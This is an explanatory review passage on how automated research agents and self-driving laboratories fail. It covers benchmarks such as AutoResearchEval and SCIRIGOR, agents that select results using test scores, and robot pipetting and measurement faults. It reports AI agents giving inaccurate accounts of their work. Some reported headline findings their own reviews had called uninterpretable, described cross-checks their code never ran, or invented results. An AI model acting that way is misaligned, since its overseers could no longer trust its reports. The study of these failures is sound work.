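In the later study, the measurement went wrong in about one test in 2,200, while the steps around it went wrong in about one in 380, nearly six times as often. A laboratory that looked only at its analysers would have overestimated the reliability of the whole process.

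These shares add up to 100%, so better analysers would raise the share of errors elsewhere even if the handling of samples stayed the same. Not every error before the measurement is a handoff fault, since a nurse can draw the blood badly. The researchers also found errors by investigating results that looked questionable, so they could have missed measurements that were slightly off. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that people who automate one stage should expect most of the remaining errors to occur before or after it.

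The surrounding steps can improve too. Errors before the measurement fell from about 3.2 to 1.9 per thousand tests between the two studies.

### What typed interfaces and provenance records would catch

Software engineers have two standard defences against bad handoffs. A typed interface specifies what an output must contain, such as its fields, units and permitted values, and a program enforces these requirements before the next stage starts. A provenance record lists the inputs, code and settings behind an output. The table shows how each defence applies to the faults above.

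| Fault | Typed interface | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Ester split into two pieces | Catches it only if the rules require one connected molecule | Leads back to the drawing for comparison |
| Ambiguous guides not removed | Catches it if the exclusion is a required field and the agent fills it in truthfully | Shows the missing step to anyone who compares it with the protocol |
| 5 sequences instead of 266 | Catches it only if someone has set a minimum number | Keeps the query, so that someone can rerun it |
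| Decision based on a file since replaced | Misses it, because both files have the same form | Catches it if each decision records the file version |
| Unverified claim stated as fact | Catches it if every claim must carry a source | Shows that no evidence supports the claim |
| Wrong answer in the right form | Misses it | Does not detect it, but identifies the later results that used it |

A typed interface works best on faults that break a rule somebody could have written in advance. Yi and colleagues used such a rule to find faulty processors. They set up calculations whose answer had to be a whole number, and one processor returned 405,613.25 instead of 405,760. The error is less than 0.04%, small enough to look like rounding in most research data, but the fraction revealed the fault. The same check would have missed a fault that shifted the answer by a whole number.

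Interfaces should also reject input they do not recognise. In the finance test described earlier, a stricter program would have stopped and reported the unfamiliar investment rules instead of dropping them.

How much this would help depends on how the agents fail. An automatic check could have sent the unusable model files in the fly study back for repair. But in the failed runs Lorup read, the format was always right. Requiring a number and a unit in every notebook entry would have caught the notes without values, but not the values the agent never wrote down.

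Provenance records are most useful after someone has found an error, because they can show which later decisions used the bad output. The hERG experiment suggests that an engineer needs to know this before attempting a repair. If an agent has already read the wrong file, the engineer has to correct the file and also return the agent to a point before it read it, which is possible only if the harness saved the agent's state at that point.

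## Intermediate results that look right and are not checked

Typed interfaces and provenance records do not stop a wrong number that has the right form. These silent failures are common in data analysis because a program with a mistake in a formula usually still returns a plausible result.

### A weather score that was 41% too high

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent that compared two weather forecasts, one from the AI model Aurora and one from HRES, a conventional physics-based system. The task required the error of Aurora's five-day forecast for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. The agent used the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the error at every point, averages the squares and takes the square root. Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so each latitude gets a weight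 w:

RMSE = √( Σ w·d² / (T × N × Σ w) )

Here d is the forecast error at one place and time, T is the number of times and N is the number of longitudes. The sum in the numerator covers every time, longitude and latitude, and the sum of the weights covers the latitudes.

The agent's code divided by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This made the mean squared error too large by a factor of 240/121, and the RMSE by the square root of that, about 1.41. The agent reported an RMSE of 37.9 metres, but the correct figure was about 26.9 metres.

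The mistake remained after the agent tried to fix the code. An earlier version had crashed because the array of weights did not match the shape of the data. The agent corrected the weights in the numerator but not the count in the denominator, and the program then ran.

After that, nothing looked wrong, because the same factor multiplied every RMSE and cancelled out of every ratio, percentage and ranking. Aurora still beat HRES by the right percentage. The agent had also calculated a correlation score, which does not depend on scale and was correct. Only the absolute values were wrong, but the task required one of them. The agent reviewed its own work and found no problem.

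Testing the code on a forecast that is wrong by exactly one metre everywhere would have exposed the bug, because the RMSE must then be one metre and this code would have returned 1.41. But a test on a square grid would have missed it, because dividing by the wrong count makes no difference when the two counts are equal.

An error that affects only one side of a comparison does not cancel out. Another agent modelled free zinc in cancer cells. Its report gave the normal level as 10 to 100 picomolar, but its simulated normal cell had 0.46 picomolar. The agent therefore reported increases of up to 1,300-fold, when a baseline in the normal range would have given a maximum between 6-fold and 60-fold. The agent could have found the error by comparing its two figures for normal cells, but it never did.

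### AutoResearchEval

Both examples come from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs by research agents. Fei and colleagues prepared 100 tasks from published studies in seven fields. Each task described what researchers knew at the time and what remained unresolved, but left out the published outcome. The agent had to form an idea, search the literature, run and analyse experiments, write a report and review it. Thirty of the tasks had a numerical target. Eight combinations of harness and model each attempted every task once.

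Experts read complete runs, recorded the failures they saw and sorted them into 45 patterns. An agent using Claude Opus 5 then acted as a judge. It examined the code, logs, data and report from every run, and could rerun calculations. A second pass matched each problem it found to one of the patterns. On 50 runs that three experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was κ = 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53.

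In the most common pattern, an agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported its conclusion anyway. The judge recorded this in 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%. In one run, an agent claimed that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the network had learned almost nothing and explained less than 8% of the variation. The agent recognised this in its review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

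The 82.5% is probably too high. The agents' output file had a field for the weakest point of the work, so an agent had to name a weakness even if the work was reasonably sound. The judge had instructions to look for flaws that an agent had named but not fixed, and to list 25 to 40 problems per run. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems in total, or fewer than three in the agent's self-review. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in patterns that, like this one, involve judging an agent's reasoning, and they give no separate agreement figure for this pattern.

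The quotas also make the eight systems look more alike, because the judge had to find many faults in each one. So it is hard to know how far the systems really share the same weaknesses, as Fei and colleagues argue they do.

Crashes, broken commands and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the labels. In 72.1% of runs, the judge found code that did not do what the report described, and in 60.5% it found claims that could not be traced to anything the agent had run. The agent's own files usually contained the evidence against these claims. Reports with such faults could still score well. One report described a cross-check of 44 items from historical texts, which the agent's code never did. A language model that graded the report without looking at the code gave it full marks.

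### Where an analysis first breaks

*SCIRIGOR* locates the first error more precisely because its evaluators have a correct version of every step. Each of its 100 cases starts from a figure in a published article. The agent receives the question and the data and must return working code, a file of results, a figure and a list of claims. The evaluators trace each claim back through the figure and results to the data.

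In ten sets of 100 runs, 936 runs went wrong at some step. Of these, 48.2% first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, and 30.1% failed because the code did not run or a required file was missing or invalid. Only 9.8% first went wrong in the figure, the claims or the record of where they came from.

These shares make the late stages look safer than they are, because most runs failed before reaching them. The table converts the published percentages into counts and shows how often each stage failed among the runs that had not failed earlier.

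| Stage | Runs still intact | First broke here | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code and producing the files | 1,000 | 282 | 28% |
| Selecting and transforming the data | 718 | 451 | 63% |
| Calculating the result | 267 | 111 | 42% |
| Figure, claims and provenance | 156 | 92 | 59% |

Data preparation was still the weakest stage, but 59% of the runs that reached a correct result failed on the figure, the claims or the provenance. That last row combines several requirements, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail a run. If agents had prepared the data perfectly and the other rates had stayed the same, about 17% of runs would have succeeded instead of 6%. Even 17% may be too high, since the runs that got past data preparation were probably the easier ones.

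A final claim can also be right when the files behind it are wrong. One case concerns how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery riders. The original analysis stores its estimate and both ends of the confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. If an agent converts only the estimate, its results file and figure will contain the wrong interval. It can still correctly write that workload increases by 18.0%, with an interval of 12.6% to 23.6%. The next stage would inherit the error if it read the file instead of that sentence.

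### Why internal agreement is weak evidence

When nobody knows the right answer, an obvious check is whether the parts of a report agree. *SCIRIGOR* tested this check and found that the figure matched the results file in 97.3% of runs with correct results, but also in 82.2% of runs with wrong ones.

Suppose a result is equally likely to be right or wrong before the check. If the figure agrees with it, Bayes' rule gives

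P(right | agrees) = (0.5 × 0.973) / (0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.822) ≈ 0.54

The check therefore raises confidence from 50% to 54%. The 50% starting point is realistic, since the results were wrong in 49.3% of the runs whose code worked.

A mismatch is more useful than a match. If the figure doesn't match the results, the chance that the result is right falls from 50% to about 13%. But the check detects only 18% of wrong results.

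Comparing the written claims with the results is an even weaker test of whether the results are correct. The two agreed in 91.8% of runs with correct results and 91.0% of runs with wrong ones, so agreement raises a 50% chance that the results are correct to only 50.2%.

A figure that matches an agent's claims is weak evidence that the claims are right, because the agent makes both from the same results. If it left out the wrong rows of data, even a careful plot will accurately show the wrong numbers. Going from even odds to 95% confidence would take about 18 independent checks as informative as the figure comparison, and further comparisons of this kind would not be independent. An agent's own announcement of success has the same weakness, as the inflated claim logs in ResearchFlow-Eval showed.

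### Leakage, metrics and selective reporting

A paper can be faulty even when every number in it is a genuine output of the code, because the fault can lie in how the system chose its data or results. Luo and colleagues looked for such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. The system has to develop a program that learns from examples a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

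Luo and colleagues first tested for leakage of test data into training. They reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no leakage.

In five of its runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes didn't either, so a reader would have taken the scores as results on the original test.

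The second test let the systems choose between two equally valid accuracy measures, and the team arranged the errors in the test data so that one measure looked better. Neither system consistently chose the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. When one measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the other came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as training loss. These choices look arbitrary rather than dishonest, but they can still mislead someone who compares results across runs.

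The third test found clear selective reporting. Each system has a component that picks the best of several experiments. Luo and colleagues gave this component five experiments, ranked by their scores on the training and validation data, which are the proper basis for choosing. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, the team reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else.

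| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, control | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test scores influence their choice, and The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the worst validation results nearly half the time. Choosing this way inflates the reported score because the highest test score is partly luck. If 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best of them will score almost 73% on average on a test of 1,000 examples. The harness causes the problem by showing the test scores to the component that chooses, so a developer could fix it without a better model.

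### Detecting faults from the paper and from the files

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such faults when acting as a reviewer. For each type of fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
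|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Access to the logs and code helped a great deal, but the reviewer still raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the reviewer's warnings about it would be correct. Leakage and metric misuse were rare in the systems' own work, so the team inserted many of those faults by hand. Natural faults may be easier or harder to find than the inserted ones.

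Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a system that automates part of the review by comparing a paper's claims with its code and then running the code for further evidence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar gap between papers and the files behind them. They had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write 39 computer-science papers each. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR. When the three agents reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Part of that drop may reflect harsher reviewers.

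Team members themselves also compared the papers with the underlying files, which gives firmer evidence. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex mostly wrote small, cautious studies, which leave less to get wrong but also establish less. Still, a range this wide suggests the choice of agent matters more than AutoResearchEval's totals imply. Fei and colleagues' own results also varied by model, with invented results in 3 to 36 of each model's 100 runs.

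### Checkers that read only the summary

A pipeline can include its own reviewer, but the reviewer may see only what the previous stage recorded. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six specialised agents and Claude Code. Three of the attempts failed.

One of the failures involved a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. While rebuilding an existing method for comparison, Claude Code fed the network zeros instead of the real rewards. One part of the network, the critic, learns from rewards, so it learned nothing. The other parts kept training and the experiment went ahead, so the error spread into their training, the plots and the evaluation scores.

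The agent that evaluated experiments did reject this experiment because the rebuilt method performed 95% below its established benchmark, but only after the whole experiment had run. The check also depended on a known score for comparison, which a new method would not have.

In the one successful attempt, the evaluating agent missed degenerate outputs, and people had to find them. Trehan and Chopra attribute this kind of miss to agents relying on the previous stage's reports instead of the raw logs. A conference for AI-written research later accepted the resulting paper, which also passed the organisers' code audit. Four attempts with 2025 models are too few to show how common such misses are, but they show how a reviewing agent can repeat the mistake it is supposed to find, because the evidence may already be missing from the report it reads.

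### Accuracy by type of statement in Kosmos reports

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours in repeated cycles of parallel data analyses and literature searches. It links every statement in its reports to a paper or to the code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three reports was right. The experts did their own analysis or literature search without seeing Kosmos's code or citations.

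They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% for statements from the literature (23 of 28) and 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret the two together (11 of 19).

With a sample of only 19, the true accuracy rate for synthesis could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Synthesis may also be less accurate because it depends on the other two kinds of work. If an interpretation needs one correct analysis and one correct reading of the literature, and these fail independently, both will be right about 70% of the time. That is within the range, so the audit doesn't show whether Kosmos reasons poorly when it combines findings or mostly repeats earlier mistakes.

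The statements a scientist would most want to build on were the least reliable. Kosmos's developers ran the audit and chose the three reports as representative, so Kosmos's reports in general could be less accurate than the audit found.

### The comparison with human research

Scientists also make coding errors, leave out failed experiments and keep conclusions that their own caveats undermine. Even the scientists' reference code for the fly tasks had bugs, and researchers selected favourable results long before they had agents. It would be unfair to reject automated pipelines for faults that people accept in one another's work.

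This reply is convincing about the kinds of fault, but the studies above don't give the figures needed to compare how often they occur. Fei and colleagues say that a human researcher who found a broken baseline would have to fix it before publishing. They did not test this, and a judge told to find at least 28 problems would probably find many in a human project too. Zhang and colleagues scored 200 human papers, but only from the manuscripts, so they don't know how many of those papers did not match their files. Their automated reviewer was also a poor judge of quality. It gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, whereas human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02.

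*SCIRIGOR* cannot provide a baseline either, because it uses the scientists' own analyses as its answer key and excludes those that did not reproduce. In a fair comparison, the same auditors would review the complete files from human and automated projects on similar questions, including unpublished projects, without knowing which projects were automated.

Even if an automated pipeline and a scientist had the same error rate, a laboratory might still need more checks on the pipeline. A scientist who spends weeks analysing a dataset they prepared has many chances to notice that something looks odd, whereas a pipeline may use the dataset within minutes and never return to it. A pipeline can also produce far more results, with proportionally more wrong ones, and there may not be enough additional people to find them.

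## Laboratory faults that raise no alarm

A reviewer with the code and logs can usually reconstruct what happened in a computational analysis. In a wet laboratory, the log lists the commands the robot carried out, which may not match what happened to the liquid. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, distinguish completing an action from running a valid experiment. For example, a pump can finish its command without anyone knowing how much liquid it delivered.

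### One plate, from code to data file

A Bradford assay measures the amount of protein in a sample from the colour of a dye that binds to protein. In an automated version, a liquid-handling robot pipettes samples and standards (solutions of known protein concentration) into a plate of 96 small wells. The robot adds the dye, an arm carries the plate to an optical reader, and software uses the standards to convert colour into concentration. The table shows how five physical faults could go undetected in such a run.

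| Fault | Robot's log | Data file |
|---|---|---|
| The tip draws up air instead of sample | Transfer completed | A sample with no protein |
| A clog blocks part of the tip | Transfer completed | A sample with too little protein |
| The plate sits the wrong way round in the reader | Plate delivered and read | 96 genuine readings, assigned to the wrong wells |
| The reader drifts after measuring the standards | Reading completed | Later samples all shifted in the same direction |
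| The protein in the standards has partly broken down | Standards dispensed and read | Every sample too high |

Pipetting each sample twice would often expose the first two faults, because the two wells would give different results. An asymmetric layout of standards would reveal a turned plate. The ageing standard is harder to detect. If the stock solution is labelled 1.0 milligram per millilitre but contains 0.8, the software will overstate every sample by 25%. Duplicates will match and the calibration curve will look normal, so the laboratory needs a standard from another batch to find the error.

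### Valid code that spoils the assay

The faults in the table occur when the robot executes a correct protocol badly. A protocol can also be valid code but wrong for the assay. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for both kinds of fault on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler common in academic laboratories.

One example comes from PCR, a method that copies DNA until there is enough to detect. A PCR run includes a control with no sample DNA, so any signal there reveals contamination. If the code uses the same pipette tip for a sample and then for the control, the tip carries DNA into the control. The manufacturer's simulator accepts this code, and the robot runs it without reporting an error.

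AEGIS gives a language model the protocol's code, a reference for the robot's commands and a list of 22 rules, such as changing tips between a sample and a control. Setty and colleagues tested five models on 24 protocols. Eleven were supposedly correct protocols from Opentrons, and 13 contained one planted error each. With the rules, every model found all 13 errors and raised one to three false alarms. Without them, the models raised three to eight false alarms. Two of the supposedly correct protocols turned out to reuse tips wrongly, so even a manufacturer's tutorial can contain this kind of mistake.

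Each planted error broke a rule on the list, so the test doesn't measure how well AEGIS finds mistakes that no rule covers. AEGIS caught all 13 errors, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 25%.

An agent can introduce this kind of mistake while fixing another. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents set up and supervise experiments while a statistical optimiser chooses most of them. In one campaign, a robot called RoboChem-Flex used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to measure how much product a reaction had made. NMR identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The product contained fluorine, so the instrument had to measure fluorine nuclei.

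The agent's first request did not specify a fluorine measurement, so the instrument defaulted to hydrogen. The run stopped with an error because the requested acquisition time was invalid for the default method. The agent changed the time, which would have removed the error but left the wrong method in place. The agent had earlier suggested confirming the default with the laboratory, but it was an operator who caught the mistake. Otherwise, the software would have looked for a fluorine signal in a hydrogen spectrum and probably reported a yield of zero.

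### Watching the pipette

Some liquid handlers can detect bad pipetting as it happens. Setty and colleagues describe Hamilton machines, priced at $100,000 to $300,000, that record the pressure in each pipetting channel over time and compare it with the expected curve. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor, so AEGIS monitors the pipette with a webcam.

The software takes four pictures of the tip for each well: after it draws up liquid, on the way to the well, while it dispenses and afterwards. It has learned 15 visual patterns from 26 normal wells and tries to rebuild each new set of pictures from them. The anomaly score is

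score = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the original set of pictures and x̂ is the rebuilt version. A tip that still holds liquid after dispensing should fit the normal patterns poorly and get a high score. During a run, the software compares each score with those from the run's first six wells and sends unusual cases to a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. Only this second model can pause the robot.

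Setty and colleagues first tested the scoring step alone on recorded pictures. It caught 23 of 36 planted faults, including 5 of 6 cases where the pipette dispensed nothing, but only 1 of 6 air bubbles. It also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells, almost the same proportion as for faulty ones. Ten wells are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the result shows why a robot should not be stopped on the scoring step alone.

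They then planted faults in live runs, five for each condition. The table shows how many of these faults AEGIS caught in its default mode and in a mode that sends every well after the first six to the vision-language model.

| Fault and liquid | Default | Every well to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
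| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

The failure on water matters because many reagents are colourless, and a clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Setty and colleagues suggest adding a camera above the plate to measure how much liquid reached it. The model also did worse than the default mode when the pipette drew up nothing, because a tip that was never filled looks the same after dispensing as one that emptied normally.

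The comparison with the first six wells also assumes that those wells are normal. AEGIS can tolerate one bad well among them, but if several have the same fault, it may treat the fault as normal.

When AEGIS does catch a fault, the robot stops about 13 seconds after the failed dispense, at the next point where the protocol allows a pause. That was soon enough in the test because the robot discarded the tip after every well. If a protocol reuses the tip, the robot could contaminate the next well before it stops.

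### How a false reading affects the next experiment

In a fixed plan of 96 experiments, a false reading from one well usually spoils one result. In a self-driving laboratory, it can also change which experiments come next. The optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict untested conditions. In the simplest version, after one measurement y, the prediction for a similar mixture is

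prediction = m + ρ(y − m)

where m is the value the model expected beforehand and ρ is the correlation it assumes between the two mixtures. Suppose the model expected 75 and the correlation is 0.8. A true reading of 70 gives a prediction of 71 for the similar mixture, but a false reading of 180 gives 159. Either reading reduces the model's uncertainty about that mixture by 40%, so the false one makes the model both wrong and more confident.

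A falsely poor result is more likely to go uncorrected than a falsely good one. The optimiser runs more experiments near a result that looks good, and these may expose the error, but it avoids the area around a result that looks poor and collects no more data there.

Möller and colleagues saw this happen when La Agente Óptima searched for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent that would give a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets a surface) of 65°. The agents' program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, an extremely poor result. One proposed mixture contained 60% ethanol, but the robot could only reach about 50%, so the program recorded 180° for a mixture that nobody had made. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol.

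After the agent corrected the ethanol limit, a physical fault caused the same problem. A backlight moved slightly, and the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. As a result, the program recorded 180° for two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best ones so far. The experimentalist found the cause but did not tell the agent.

When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results. The new program would repeat a failed measurement up to twice and leave the result blank if it still failed. In the final experiment, the agent chose the highest ethanol concentration the robot could make and got 67.8°, the best result. The false readings had led the search away from the region containing that mixture.

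A failed measurement can also return a plausible number. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the NMR software rejected a result if the product's signal was too broad. One set of conditions failed this check with a yield of 25.0%, but a repeat passed at 48.5%. Another failed twice, at 27.0% and 25.7%, before passing at 45.1%. Without the check, the optimiser would have received yields a little over half the accepted values for some of the best conditions in the search.

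But repeating a measurement until it passes can also mislead. In the second case, the two rejected values agreed closely with each other and differed from the accepted one. The agent had advised against a third attempt because it might pass by chance, but the operator asked for one. No two of the 23 experiments in the final record used exactly the same conditions, so the record doesn't show how much accepted yields vary when an experiment is repeated.

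### Which faults restart automatically

RoboChem-Flex ran unattended overnight, so its control software had to determine which faults to handle itself. An experiment can stop without sending an error, leaving a status record that still shows it as running. To catch this, the software checks whether the experiment is still running whenever someone requests the robot's status, and separately in the background. If the check is inconclusive, the software reports "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone, because destroying a running experiment would be worse than discovering late that it had stopped.

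If the experiment has definitely failed, the software checks the cause. The robot already recovers from device errors it recognises, so any device errors left for the software to handle are unexpected. The software restarts the campaign unless the fault would clearly happen again, as with an impossible recipe.

The software identifies repeated faults by the type of error and the device or setting involved, ignoring the message text because it contains volumes and times that change with every run. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the software stops restarting and requires a person. The count resets only after a successful run or when a person takes responsibility for the robot, so restarting the server does not clear it.

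The table combines these rules with those that the agents' own program applied to measurements later in the campaign.

| Fault | Automatic response | When a person has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A device drops out or a sensor times out, and the experiment dies | Restart the campaign | If the same fault occurs twice in a row |
| Configuration error, impossible recipe or programming fault | No restart | Immediately |
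| The robot needs help with a vial during a run | Pause and keep the experiment alive | Immediately, to correct the layout so that the run can resume |
| The control server stops during a campaign | Mark unfinished runs as failed | Before work can resume, to set up the robot again |
| The NMR result fails its quality check | Repeat the same conditions up to three times | If the third repeat fails |
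| The yield is zero but the result passes its check | Accept the result | If there are five in a row |

Before each run, a technician must also confirm that the vials in the machine match the planned layout. If the technician misses a swapped vial, the later rules may not reveal it.

Restarting after an unknown fault is reasonable for temporary device problems, especially since the software never counts an interrupted run as a result. But most of these rules take effect only after an error, a dead process or a failed check. The rule about repeated zeros is the main defence against a measurement that runs normally but gives a wrong answer.

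That rule did not trigger when results became questionable near the end of the campaign. After yields of 58.8% and 54.5%, the next four were 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. All four passed the check and went to the optimiser, and no more than two zeros occurred in a row. After the next run failed outright, a technician said to discard everything from the first attempt at the 54.5% result onwards, including the two good yields.

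Möller and colleagues do not say what went wrong. The name of the robot's next campaign refers to freshly refilled stocks, so one guess is that the reagents had run low or aged. The software could have compared the zeros with recent successes under similar conditions, or repeated an earlier successful experiment to see whether it still worked.

A zero yield can also be genuine. When the first experiment gave one, the operator asked the agent to examine the raw spectrum. The agent found no clear peak where the product should appear, but a strong fluorine signal elsewhere. This supported the zero, although a spectrum can't show whether the robot added the right reagents.

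### Inspection and repair

Mobile robots and robotic arms can also drop vials or put them in the wrong place. In *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) use vision-language models to help robots locate equipment and inspect their work. Setty and colleagues point out that LIRA inspects each action only after the robot has finished it. A robot that recognises a misplaced vial may also be unable to move it to the right place.

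Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, tested fault detection and recovery together. They simulated a chemistry laboratory and introduced faults by disturbing the robot arm's position or grip, changing physical properties such as friction, and skipping steps or substituting objects in the task. This produced more than 20,000 recordings of successful and failed attempts at over 70 tasks. They trained a vision-language model on these recordings to detect a fault, find the frame where it began and suggest a correction.

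| Test setting | Fault detection accuracy | Correct frame |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and objects | 90.8% | 77.2% |
| New objects | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| New scenes | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| New scenes and new objects | 71.0% | 41.4% |

The last row is probably the best guide to how the model would perform in another laboratory, though even that is optimistic because the training data were all synthetic. On new scenes with new objects, the general-purpose model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 62.8% for detection, so specialised training had lost most of its advantage.

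For the recovery test, the model supervised two existing robot-control systems, and a fixed dictionary translated its corrections into movements. Total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200 trials. Success rates improved in all eight combinations of task and control system, which is encouraging, but the gains of 4 to 16 percentage points amount to only one to four extra successes in each combination's 25 trials. Pouring, where a robot cannot easily undo a spill, still failed in more than half of the trials.

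When a robot cannot recover, a person can take over, even from another room. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had six people with little experience control a robot arm using a camera and a three-dimensional mouse. Over 86 trials, they finished an interrupted vial transfer, replaced a missing vial holder or picked up a dropped vial.

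Wu and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the arm. One used a single knob for every movement, while the other assigned two of the rotations to separate keys. The separate keys made repairs about 26 seconds faster on average. They also raised the success rate for the interrupted transfer from 71% to 86%, a difference of only two trials.

In a second experiment, eight people each made 12 attempts to steer the arm around obstacles and align it with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded on their first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. Most early failures came from overextending the arm or moving it into a position where it was hard to control. A laboratory that relies on remote operators should therefore train them before a real fault occurs.

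Both experiments used visible problems that the operators already knew about. Remote control could shorten the interruption after a dropped vial, but somebody must first notice the fault. A camera on the arm won't show that a reagent has aged.

### How often the faults occur

Setty and colleagues planted faults, Wang and colleagues simulated them, and Wu and colleagues staged them. These experiments can test detection and repair, but they do not measure how often liquid handlers or mobile robots fail in routine use. The hospital error rates described earlier do not measure this either, because they come from different machines and count only errors that somebody found.

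Small differences in the fault rate matter when a robot makes many transfers. If each transfer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, about 9% of plates with 96 transfers will contain at least one fault. At 1 in 10,000, about 1% will. A laboratory could measure its rate by regularly dispensing a dye of known concentration, with the pipettes and volumes it uses for experiments, and comparing every well with the expected reading. This test would miss faults that occur only with other liquids, such as foam or clogging, and faults in the reader that affect every well equally.

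## What whole campaigns in self-driving laboratories show

Judging how a self-driving laboratory performs over weeks of real work requires looking at complete campaigns, including how much ran without people, what people did, and whether the scientific conclusion held up. In the best-documented case, robots carried out hundreds of experiments, and the problems arose when software identified the products.

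### The A-Lab's first campaign

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, it ran 21 experiments a day. *Nature* later corrected the paper, which is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

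The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, but that were missing from a large database of known crystal structures. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots made the powder and measured it. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm used the reactions observed so far to propose a better recipe.

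| Work | Software and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Reduced the database to 146 candidates that are stable in air | Wrote the selection rules and chose targets with readily available ingredients |
| Supplies | Weighed out the powders | Loaded vials, crucibles and bottles of powder, and refilled them |
| Synthesis | Mixed, heated and ground the samples | Dealt with hardware faults |
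| Measurement | Took an eight-minute X-ray scan of each sample | Cleaned the sample holders |
| Identification | Named the compounds in each sample and estimated their proportions | Analysed the scan when the automatic fit was poor |
| Next recipe | Chose the ingredients and temperature | No routine role |

Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. The campaign could tolerate that because it needed just one good recipe per target, but the identification step had to be reliable enough to show which recipes had worked.

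### How the software identified the powders

X-rays scatter from the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. The angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and the peak heights depend on which atoms are in which positions. A mixture produces the peaks of all its compounds, and some of these peaks overlap.

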